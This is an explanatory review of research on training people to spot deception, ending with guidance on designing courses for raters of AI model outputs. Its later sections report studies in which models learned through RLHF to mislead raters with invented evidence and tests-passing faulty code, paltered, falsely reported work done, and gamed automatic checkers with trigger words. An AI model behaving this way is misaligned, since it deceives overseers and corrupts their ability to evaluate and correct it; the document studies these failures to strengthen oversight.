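The second experiment compared three kinds of feedback. The simplest, which told people only whether they were right, lowered ratings of misinformation by 0.35 and raised ratings of real news by 0.47. People who were also given information about manipulation techniques did no better on real news than those given the simplest feedback, and were not clearly better at recognising misinformation than those who only played the game. Leder and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have distracted them.

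The third kind of feedback had the largest effects (0.71 and 0.74), but it also included the ideal ratings, 1 for misinformation and 7 for real news. A player who already rated false posts 3 and true posts 5 could change those ratings to 1 and 7 without learning anything about which posts were false. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback rewards black-and-white thinking.

The other four experiments used people who came to play the games online. Two compared versions with and without feedback, one for Bad News and one for Harmony Square, a similar game about an election campaign. The table shows how much average ratings changed on the seven-point scale.

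| Game | Feedback | False news | Real news | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Playing the game Harmony Square without feedback lowered trust in true and false news almost equally. Players who received feedback trusted true news more than they had before the game. Their trust in false news fell less than it did among players without feedback, so nearly all the benefit came from recognising true headlines.

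Some of this may be a change in threshold. Harmony Square players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning not to be too sceptical. That advice would raise ratings of real news whether or not players could identify it. The AUC, which such a shift does not affect, rose by 0.39 standard deviations in Harmony Square with feedback but by only 0.06 in Bad News. Leder and colleagues also collected data on the two versions at different times instead of randomly assigning players to them.

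Feedback without the game has been less successful. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) assigned 282 people to four groups. One group practised telling true headlines from fake ones with feedback, one did the same practice as a game, one played Bad News, and one had no training. The researchers found no significant difference in how well the groups could tell true headlines from fake ones.

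The headlines may explain the conflict. Leder and colleagues took the posts in their first two experiments from earlier studies of Bad News, and chose the misinformation to illustrate the techniques in the game. One post, for instance, claimed that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the price of Bitcoin. Feedback can quickly teach people what such posts look like, but that may not help them spot a false report written like ordinary news. Researchers still need to test the same feedback on headlines that other people have collected.

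### The dispute over the combined evidence

Supporters of inoculation have since published a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They conclude that both games and videos help people tell misinformation from reliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

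That is more data than the critics had, and the method separates skill from bias. However, Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as misinformation that is unrealistically easy to recognise, more of them won't remove it. Stafford has moved towards thinking that inoculation works, but still sees room for doubt, partly because an independent study found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

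In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, also considered it not yet clear whether training and warnings help people tell true information from false or only make them more sceptical. They were assembling a meta-analysis of many kinds of both.

Simchon and colleagues' result is strong evidence that inoculation can improve discrimination. But it doesn't establish that a particular game will do so for headlines unlike those its developers use. Someone choosing a game should ask for a test with headlines chosen by other people, including many true ones.

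The two sides also disagree about how much harm extra suspicion does. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. Someone who disbelieves the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse vaccination, which in their view is more dangerous than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. Leder and colleagues call such warnings exaggerated. They argue that a person who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it. They also cite British research that linked lower regional vaccine uptake to belief in fake news but found no association between uptake and belief in real news.

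Leder and colleagues are probably right that one short game won't destroy anyone's trust in vaccines. Even so, news readers have less reason than judges in lie-detection experiments to become more suspicious. Those judges tend to believe people, while news readers seem to lean slightly towards disbelief. Pfänder and Altay compared people's errors on true and false news in 303 results from 67 papers. In 203 of those results, people made more errors on true news. Most people also see far more true news than false, so a small increase in suspicion affects many more true stories than false ones.

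### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful link. Employers can send staff imitation phishing emails to see who is fooled, so researchers can study training during ordinary work.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomised experiment at a large American healthcare organisation. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. The experiment covered two common kinds of training: an annual computer security course, and embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a simulated attack immediately sees a lesson about it.

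Ho and colleagues conclude that workplace phishing training offers limited value. They found no significant relationship between whether employees had recently taken the annual training course and whether they fell for simulated phishing emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that the training reduced phishing rates by 1.7%. A reduction this small offers little protection, because an attacker who emails thousands of employees needs only one to click.

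An organisation can't tell from clicks on fake emails whether employees have become more skilled or more suspicious unless it also records how often they ignore or report genuine emails. The ambiguity matters less here because a large increase in either skill or suspicion should have reduced clicks by more than was observed.

Workplace training also has to work for people who aren't looking for deception. Lie-detection experiments don't test this because they ask participants to judge every statement. An employee who opens an email between appointments may never consider whether it is genuine, in which case knowing the signs of phishing doesn't help.

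### Recognising machine-written text

Early attempts to teach people to recognise machine-written text had poor results. Clark and colleagues tested people on stories, news articles and recipes in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). Without training, people could not distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The researchers then tried three short kinds of training, which used detailed instructions, annotated examples or pairs of texts to compare. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and the improvement was not significant across the three types of text.

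More recent results are far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine-written articles came from commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who often used such models for writing were very accurate without any special training or feedback, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. Their majority vote also beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the machine's text had been paraphrased or altered to seem more human.

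Each of the five people could be less accurate than their majority vote. If they made their mistakes independently, each would have to be right only about 93% of the time for the vote to be wrong once in 300. That is still remarkable skill. If five lie-detection judges with 54% accuracy voted in the same way, their majority would be right only about 57% of the time.

A likely reason for the difference is that a few language models produce an enormous number of texts, and each model's texts share recurring patterns. Russell and colleagues report that the experts relied heavily on particular words, along with more complex features of the text. Someone who has read hundreds of answers from a model has long experience with one sender, whereas lie-detection judges usually meet a new sender every time. If this explanation is right, the skill could fade when the models change, unless people keep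 using the new ones.

The study does not prove that using language models creates the skill, because people who use them a lot may differ from other people in other ways. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (Milička and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of learning. The researchers showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer either after every pair or only at the end.

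When people had to pick which of two texts was machine-written, immediate feedback made them more accurate. Greater suspicion can't explain this, because each pair contained exactly one machine-written text. Feedback also made their confidence more realistic, whereas people who didn't get it made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

Feedback has hardly helped people detect lies. A typical cue to lying is so unreliable that a trainee would need about 270 statements to notice that it works at all. By the same calculation, a trainee would notice a cue that was right 80% of the time after about 11 texts. The training method is similar for detecting machine-written text, but that text has cues people can learn.

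### Recognising machine-made faces

Experiments on images point the same way. People judge some artificial faces to be human more often than they do real ones. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a course of 15 to 20 minutes that corrects this. It has three parts:

1. Trainees learn which of their instincts mislead them. People take well-proportioned, familiar faces for human, although these qualities are more common in artificial ones. A memorable face, which people tend to think artificial, is more likely to be real.
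2. They learn useful signs that people often overlook, such as a perfectly polished image.
3. They learn to ignore signs that don't help, such as smooth skin or a smile.

The researchers tested more than 600 people in several experiments, some of which compared trained and untrained groups. Training raised people's accuracy at spotting artificial faces from below chance to above chance, and the improvement was still present 20 days later. Seabrooke, a critic of Bad News who helped lead the research, reports that trainees caught more artificial faces and mistook fewer real faces for artificial ones, as expected if they had become better at telling the two apart.

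Such a short course can work partly because people start out below chance. Someone who is right 40% of the time would be right 60% of the time if they reversed every answer. Untrained people already notice something informative but draw the wrong conclusion from it. There is no such easy gain in lie detection, because judges' intuitions already match the weak cues fairly well.

The features a course teaches also matter. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports that teaching people to look for specific visual flaws has proved largely ineffective, so the researchers taught people to use their overall impression of a face instead, and all the participants improved. For example, artificial faces tend to look less emotional than real ones, according to Sutherland, who worked on the study, in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot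 AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*.

Training also appears to add to natural ability instead of replacing it. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary people and super-recognisers, people exceptionally good with faces, in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Both groups did better than untrained people, by a similar amount. An organisation could therefore both select people for ability and train them, which makes more sense here than in lie detection, where researchers still dispute whether rare experts exist.

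### Who wrote a text and whether it misleads

None of this shows that people can learn to recognise a false answer. The word choices that mark text as machine-written can appear just as often in correct answers as in wrong ones. A rater who scores an AI model's outputs already knows that a machine wrote them all, so being able to recognise machine-written text does not help the rater identify the false ones.

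Suppose a model summarises two contracts in the same fluent style. One summary is accurate, and the other leaves out a clause that allows the landlord to end the lease at a month's notice. An expert like those in Russell and colleagues' study might identify both as machine-written within seconds, but only someone who reads the contracts will find the missing clause. A person who treats a machine's style as a warning sign would distrust both summaries equally, without being able to tell which one is accurate.

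### Models that learn to win approval

Raters' own scores can also shape the outputs they see later, a problem with no close counterpart in experiments with recorded liars. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model that predicts what people will approve. They then train the original model to produce outputs with higher predicted approval. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look convincing, the model can learn to produce more of them.

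In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how accurately people judged model outputs from before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long reading passages and wrote computer programs. People had only a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with the right answers.

After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them.

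These changes are large compared with the usual effects of training people. In Frank and Feeley's meta-analysis, courses raised accuracy on lies by six points. A course that helped raters by the same amount would recover only about a quarter of what they lost on the question task.

The rise in accepted errors could mean that people became more trusting, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose they accepted 40% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones before RLHF, and 64% and 87% afterward. They would have become more trusting, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would be unchanged. The remedy depends on the cause. A warning might correct too much trust, but if wrong answers have become harder to distinguish from right ones, raters need a better way to check them.

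Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correct answers, such as programs that passed every test in the full set. The models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing because the models weren't rewarded for improving them, and people tended to answer that they were unsure. A rater who relies on the quality of an explanation can therefore accept a wrong answer with a good argument or doubt a right answer with a poor one.

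The experiment compared models, not ways of preparing raters, so it can't show whether a course would have helped. The research on games, phishing, authorship and faces can't show this either, because none of those studies tested training in how to check whether a model's answer was correct. A direct test would give trained and untrained raters the same correct and incorrect outputs and compare how many of each kind the two groups accepted.

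Such a test would also need outputs from a model trained on the ratings of people who had taken the course. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the model learned to make fewer of the common errors that people check for, while still writing programs that failed. If a course taught raters to check for other errors, a model trained on their scores could learn to avoid those too. Raters who did well on the old model's outputs might then do no better on the new model's than before the course.

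## Designing a training for raters of model outputs

A course for raters should teach them to check outputs instead of looking for suspicious signs, and its designers should count false alarms as well as catches. Both recommendations are inferences from research on lie detection and studies of people who rate model outputs. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of training raters to catch misleading outputs.

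### Deciding what raters should catch

An output can mislead in several ways, and each needs a different check. For example, a company might ask a model to analyse a spreadsheet of its sales.

| Problem | Example | How a rater can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim | The answer gives total sales of £4.2 million, but the rows add up to £3.9 million | Redo the sum |
| Omission | The answer reports a fall in sales in March, but not that half of March's data are missing | Read the spreadsheet first and note what a good answer must mention |
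| False report of work done | The answer states that the model compared every figure with the invoices, but it never opened them | Compare the statement with a log of the model's actions |

All three answers would give the company a false belief, whatever caused them. Raters don't need to decide whether the model meant to deceive anyone, so the course should leave out theories about how liars feel or behave.

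Raters need separate practice at spotting omissions, because they will miss them if they only check whether each sentence is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of the model's responses the top rating, but on one benchmark the responses also contained more paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) and more unverified claims.

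Questions of value are a poor target for this kind of course because nobody can measure whether training makes raters better at answering a question that has no agreed answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

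### Teaching checks instead of signs

Unlike people who judge strangers on video, raters can often check whether a claim is true by running a program, opening a cited source or redoing a sum. Redoing a sum settles the question unless the rater makes a mistake, whereas even the best cues to lying are weak. The largest gains in lie detection came from interviewers who could compare a suspect's story with evidence.

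Signs such as tone are a weaker basis for a course, partly because they can disappear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of helping raters check facts. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and some had help from an AI assistant that searched the web. On the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations.

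Showing raters the assistant's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy. These raters did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong. A course should therefore have raters look at the evidence and reach a decision before they see an AI system's verdict.

Tools may help raters more than instructions do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting human preferences between pairs of responses and measured how much each improved a reward model. Preferences collected without guidelines or tools raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and task information raised it by 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other AI models as well raised it by 3.2. These scores don't measure how well raters catch misleading outputs, but they are some reason to provide tools before writing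 longer instructions.

Raters also need to learn how to use evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) found that people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

It seems sensible to teach raters to look for evidence against an output. They could search for the opposite claim, read what comes after a quoted passage, or try an input that might break a program. Programmers don't necessarily try such inputs unprompted. In a pilot for the RLHF study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

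Training can't make up for a time limit that is too short for raters to check the output. On the reading task in that study, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading it all would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so telling them to be more thorough would probably have achieved little. Designers should time experienced people doing the checks before setting a limit.

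Training can't help raters verify a claim when the evidence is missing. For example, if a model claims to have compared figures with invoices and no log exists, a rater can't determine whether it did. In such cases, raters should be able to answer "can't tell", and developers should supply the missing record.

Some published guidelines give raters something to compare outputs with. Climate Policy Radar's *Annotation Guidebook for Generative AI Data Labelling* describes a tool that shows raters the sources the model used. In FaithBench's *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines*, raters compare parts of a model's written reasoning with the steps the model must have taken to solve the problem.

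### Practice items and feedback

Practice items need known answers, which are hard to establish when errors are subtle. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in model responses, offers a useful procedure. Both people and models suggest possible errors, because people miss some, but an error counts only if all the human validators agree. Requiring agreement makes the items reliable but excludes disputed errors, so the items may be easier than real work.

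The outputs should come from several models so that trainees can't succeed by learning one model's style. Designers should reserve the outputs of at least one model for the final test and use different tasks for practice and testing.

The items should also include sound outputs that look suspicious and misleading ones that look careful. A sound output might admit uncertainty, contain an awkward sentence or report a surprising but true fact. A misleading one might have tidy headings and cite real sources that don't support it. If half of the confident answers and half of the hesitant ones are misleading, trainees can't succeed by judging tone. These items should also help keep the course from simply making raters more suspicious.

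Feedback should name the error and show how to find it. For example, "the cited report covers 2023, not 2024, which you can see by opening the link and checking the title page" teaches a check the trainee can use again. When a trainee flags a sound output, the feedback should explain why the suspicious feature was harmless. Explanations should be short, because extra information about manipulation techniques did not help players of the news games.

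Basic instruction can be short. In *Ara-HOPE* (2025), two evaluators of Arabic translations watched a 25-minute video, studied definitions of each type of error with correct and incorrect examples, and used a decision tree to classify errors. They also had several feedback sessions. The project had no untrained group, so it provides a model for a course but no evidence that the course works.

Trainers can give more precise feedback if raters mark the passage they object to. Otherwise, a rater who flags the right output for the wrong reason looks successful. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who marked passages took 455 seconds per pair of responses, versus 419 for those who only chose the better response.

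Passing a test is weak evidence that a rater can catch misleading outputs. *MENLO* (2025), which studied how natural model responses sound in 47 languages, gave annotators live training and practice tests with known answers. Anyone who scored below 80% had to retrain. If a course on misleading outputs used the same pass mark and 20% of its test items were misleading, a rater who approved everything would pass. The test needs one minimum score for misleading outputs and another for the rest.

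Employers can also hide items with known answers in raters' ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using such items to encourage careful work. Employers could also use them to learn whether trained raters keep checking when misleading outputs are rare, which they can't learn from a quiz.

### Comparing the course with extra time

Raters who learn to check outputs will probably work more slowly, and the extra time alone might improve their judgments. A trial therefore needs four groups, all with the same tools:

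- raters with the usual instructions and time limit
- raters with the usual instructions and as much time as trained raters need
- raters who take a bogus course and have that longer limit
- raters who take the real course and have that longer limit

The bogus course could teach raters to look at sentence length and punctuation, if neither indicates misleading outputs in the test.

Results from Jain and colleagues show why the second group matters. Unassisted raters were 75.1% accurate in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% accurate in a later one. The researchers attribute this improvement to practice. The 7.6-point gain is about twice the average gain from lie-detection training. But raters completed 25.2 judgments per hour in the first wave and an average of 13.0 across the groups in the later one, so they spent nearly twice as long on each sentence. The extra time, or weaker raters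 leaving, could explain some of the improvement.

### Why counting catches picks the wrong course

In a hypothetical example, raters assess 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are misleading. Untrained raters flag 60% of the misleading outputs and 20% of the sound ones. One course removes their bias towards approval (c falls from 0.29 to 0) without changing their discrimination (d′). Another raises d′ from 1.09 to 1.50 without changing the bias.

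| | Untrained | More suspicious | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 29.2% | 14.8% |
| Misleading outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 35 | 34 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 950 | 190 | 277 | 141 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 11% | 19% |

Raters who take the course that raises suspicion catch one more misleading output than raters who take the other course, but they also wrongly flag 136 more sound outputs. A buyer who counted only the misleading outputs caught would still choose that course. Compared with untrained raters, its raters catch five more misleading outputs and wrongly flag 87 more sound ones.

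Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. Raters who take the better course judge 84% of outputs correctly, but a rater who approved all 1,000 outputs would be correct on 95% of them and miss every deceptive one.

If a specialist spends ten minutes on each flagged output, the suspicious group's flags take about 52 hours to review and the other group's about 29. Without this review, false alarms can end up in the data used to train the next model.

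### What false alarms do to the trained model

When developers reward a model for approved outputs, a false alarm discourages a sound answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, which score a model's answers during training. When a checker's mistakes are random, the strength of the training signal is roughly proportional to a quantity called Youden's index:

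J = hit rate − false-alarm rate

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns to give better answers if J is above zero and worse ones if J is below zero. In the invented example, J is 0.40 for untrained raters. The course that makes raters more suspicious raises J to 0.42, which adds almost nothing to the signal. The course that improves their discrimination raises it to 0.53, which strengthens the signal by about a third.

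A common training method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under the formula in *Rate or Fate?*, the difference in average reward between sound and misleading outputs is then J divided by that standard deviation. It would be 0.97 for untrained raters, 0.90 for suspicious ones and 1.39 for those with better discrimination, so the course that makes raters suspicious would be slightly worse than no course. Applying this formula to human ratings is an inference, because people's mistakes are less random and developers usually train a reward model on their ratings first.

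Missed errors may do more damage than false alarms. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that when a model trained on its own judgments of its answers, rewarding wrong answers did much more harm than rejecting right ones, even when the total amount of error was the same. This is a reason to make raters somewhat suspicious, and it could make the course that teaches suspicion better than no training. But in the example, the course that improves discrimination misses only one more error than the suspicion course and produces about half as many false alarms.

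The pattern of the false alarms probably matters more than their number. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models tolerate random mistakes fairly well but learn mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response. If a course teaches raters to distrust a confident tone, they will flag many confident answers that are correct, and the reward model will learn to penalise confidence. The developers may then get a model that hedges every answer, right or wrong. Raters could no longer use tone as a cue, and users would find it harder to tell which answers to trust.

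Models have adapted to automatic checkers in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect.

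That last result suggests a risk specific to training. Untrained raters have different bad habits, which may partly cancel out, but a standard course could give them all the same one. A model could more easily exploit a habit that every rater shares than one that only a few have. Designers can reduce this risk by teaching several kinds of check and by looking for patterns in the outputs that trained raters wrongly flag or approve. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a method that traces how individual ratings affect a reward model, and use it to detect common biases, in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*.

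Knowing both error rates can also help developers correct the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems by rewarding 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones. Corrections based on these rates brought results close to those from error-free rewards. But Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, so correcting for error rates can't replace a search for shared habits.

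### Retesting on newer models

A course that works on today's outputs may fail on the next model's. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automatic checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The drop might be smaller for human raters, but there is no reason to assume that their skill will carry over to stronger models.

Checks should stay useful for longer than cues, because a sum is right or wrong whichever model produced it. But specific checks can lose their value, as simple tests of computer programs did after RLHF. Trainers should retest raters on new items whenever the model changes substantially, and give the same items to an untrained group. If both groups get worse, the errors have become harder to find, but if only the trained group does, what the course taught no longer works.

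The most demanding test would use a model trained on ratings from people who had taken the course. If these raters caught fewer of its errors than of those made by a similar model trained on other ratings, the first model would probably have learned to avoid their checks.

Researchers disagree about how readily models learn to mislead raters in ordinary training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* criticises the best-known experiment. In that experiment's reading task, the software cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible.

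When the critics reran one version of the experiment with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people. The original increase of 24 percentage points in accepted errors therefore probably overestimates the effect of ordinary training. The critique also gives a reason to show raters the source, since people who can't see it can judge little besides plausibility.

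### Whether to rely on trained raters

The main argument against relying on trained raters is that other measures may achieve more. In the fact-checking study, the AI system was 87.7% accurate on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters in the first wave. A majority vote of several raters raised human accuracy to 80.6% without any training. An organisation should find out whether a course does more than the same money spent on extra raters, better tools or automatic tests.

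Human raters may also become less useful as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that people probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows. A course on checking outputs can't replace expert knowledge when an output is about advanced chemistry and the rater can't understand the source.

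But AI raters also have serious weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite AI judges that approved responses consisting only of a colon. In one training run, the judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A person would notice this immediately. Developers also need people to establish many of the known answers used to measure an AI rater's accuracy.

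People and AI systems can also make different mistakes. On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving the raters search results and quotations raised accuracy to 91.3%, although some of these raters had practised in earlier experiments.

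Training is most likely to be worthwhile on cases like these. The 280 sentences were about 15% of the total, so improving raters' accuracy on them by ten points would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Designers should therefore choose practice items from the cases that raters will receive. They should also test the course together with any AI assistance. In the later experiments, when raters were more practised, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

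A second rater could review flagged outputs before developers use the ratings for training. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested a similar step in translation work and found that a second pass improved the ratings. When the researchers planted false error marks, the second raters removed most of them, but a minority of raters often left them in place. Employers could plant false flags in the same way to find out which reviewers check the flags they are given.
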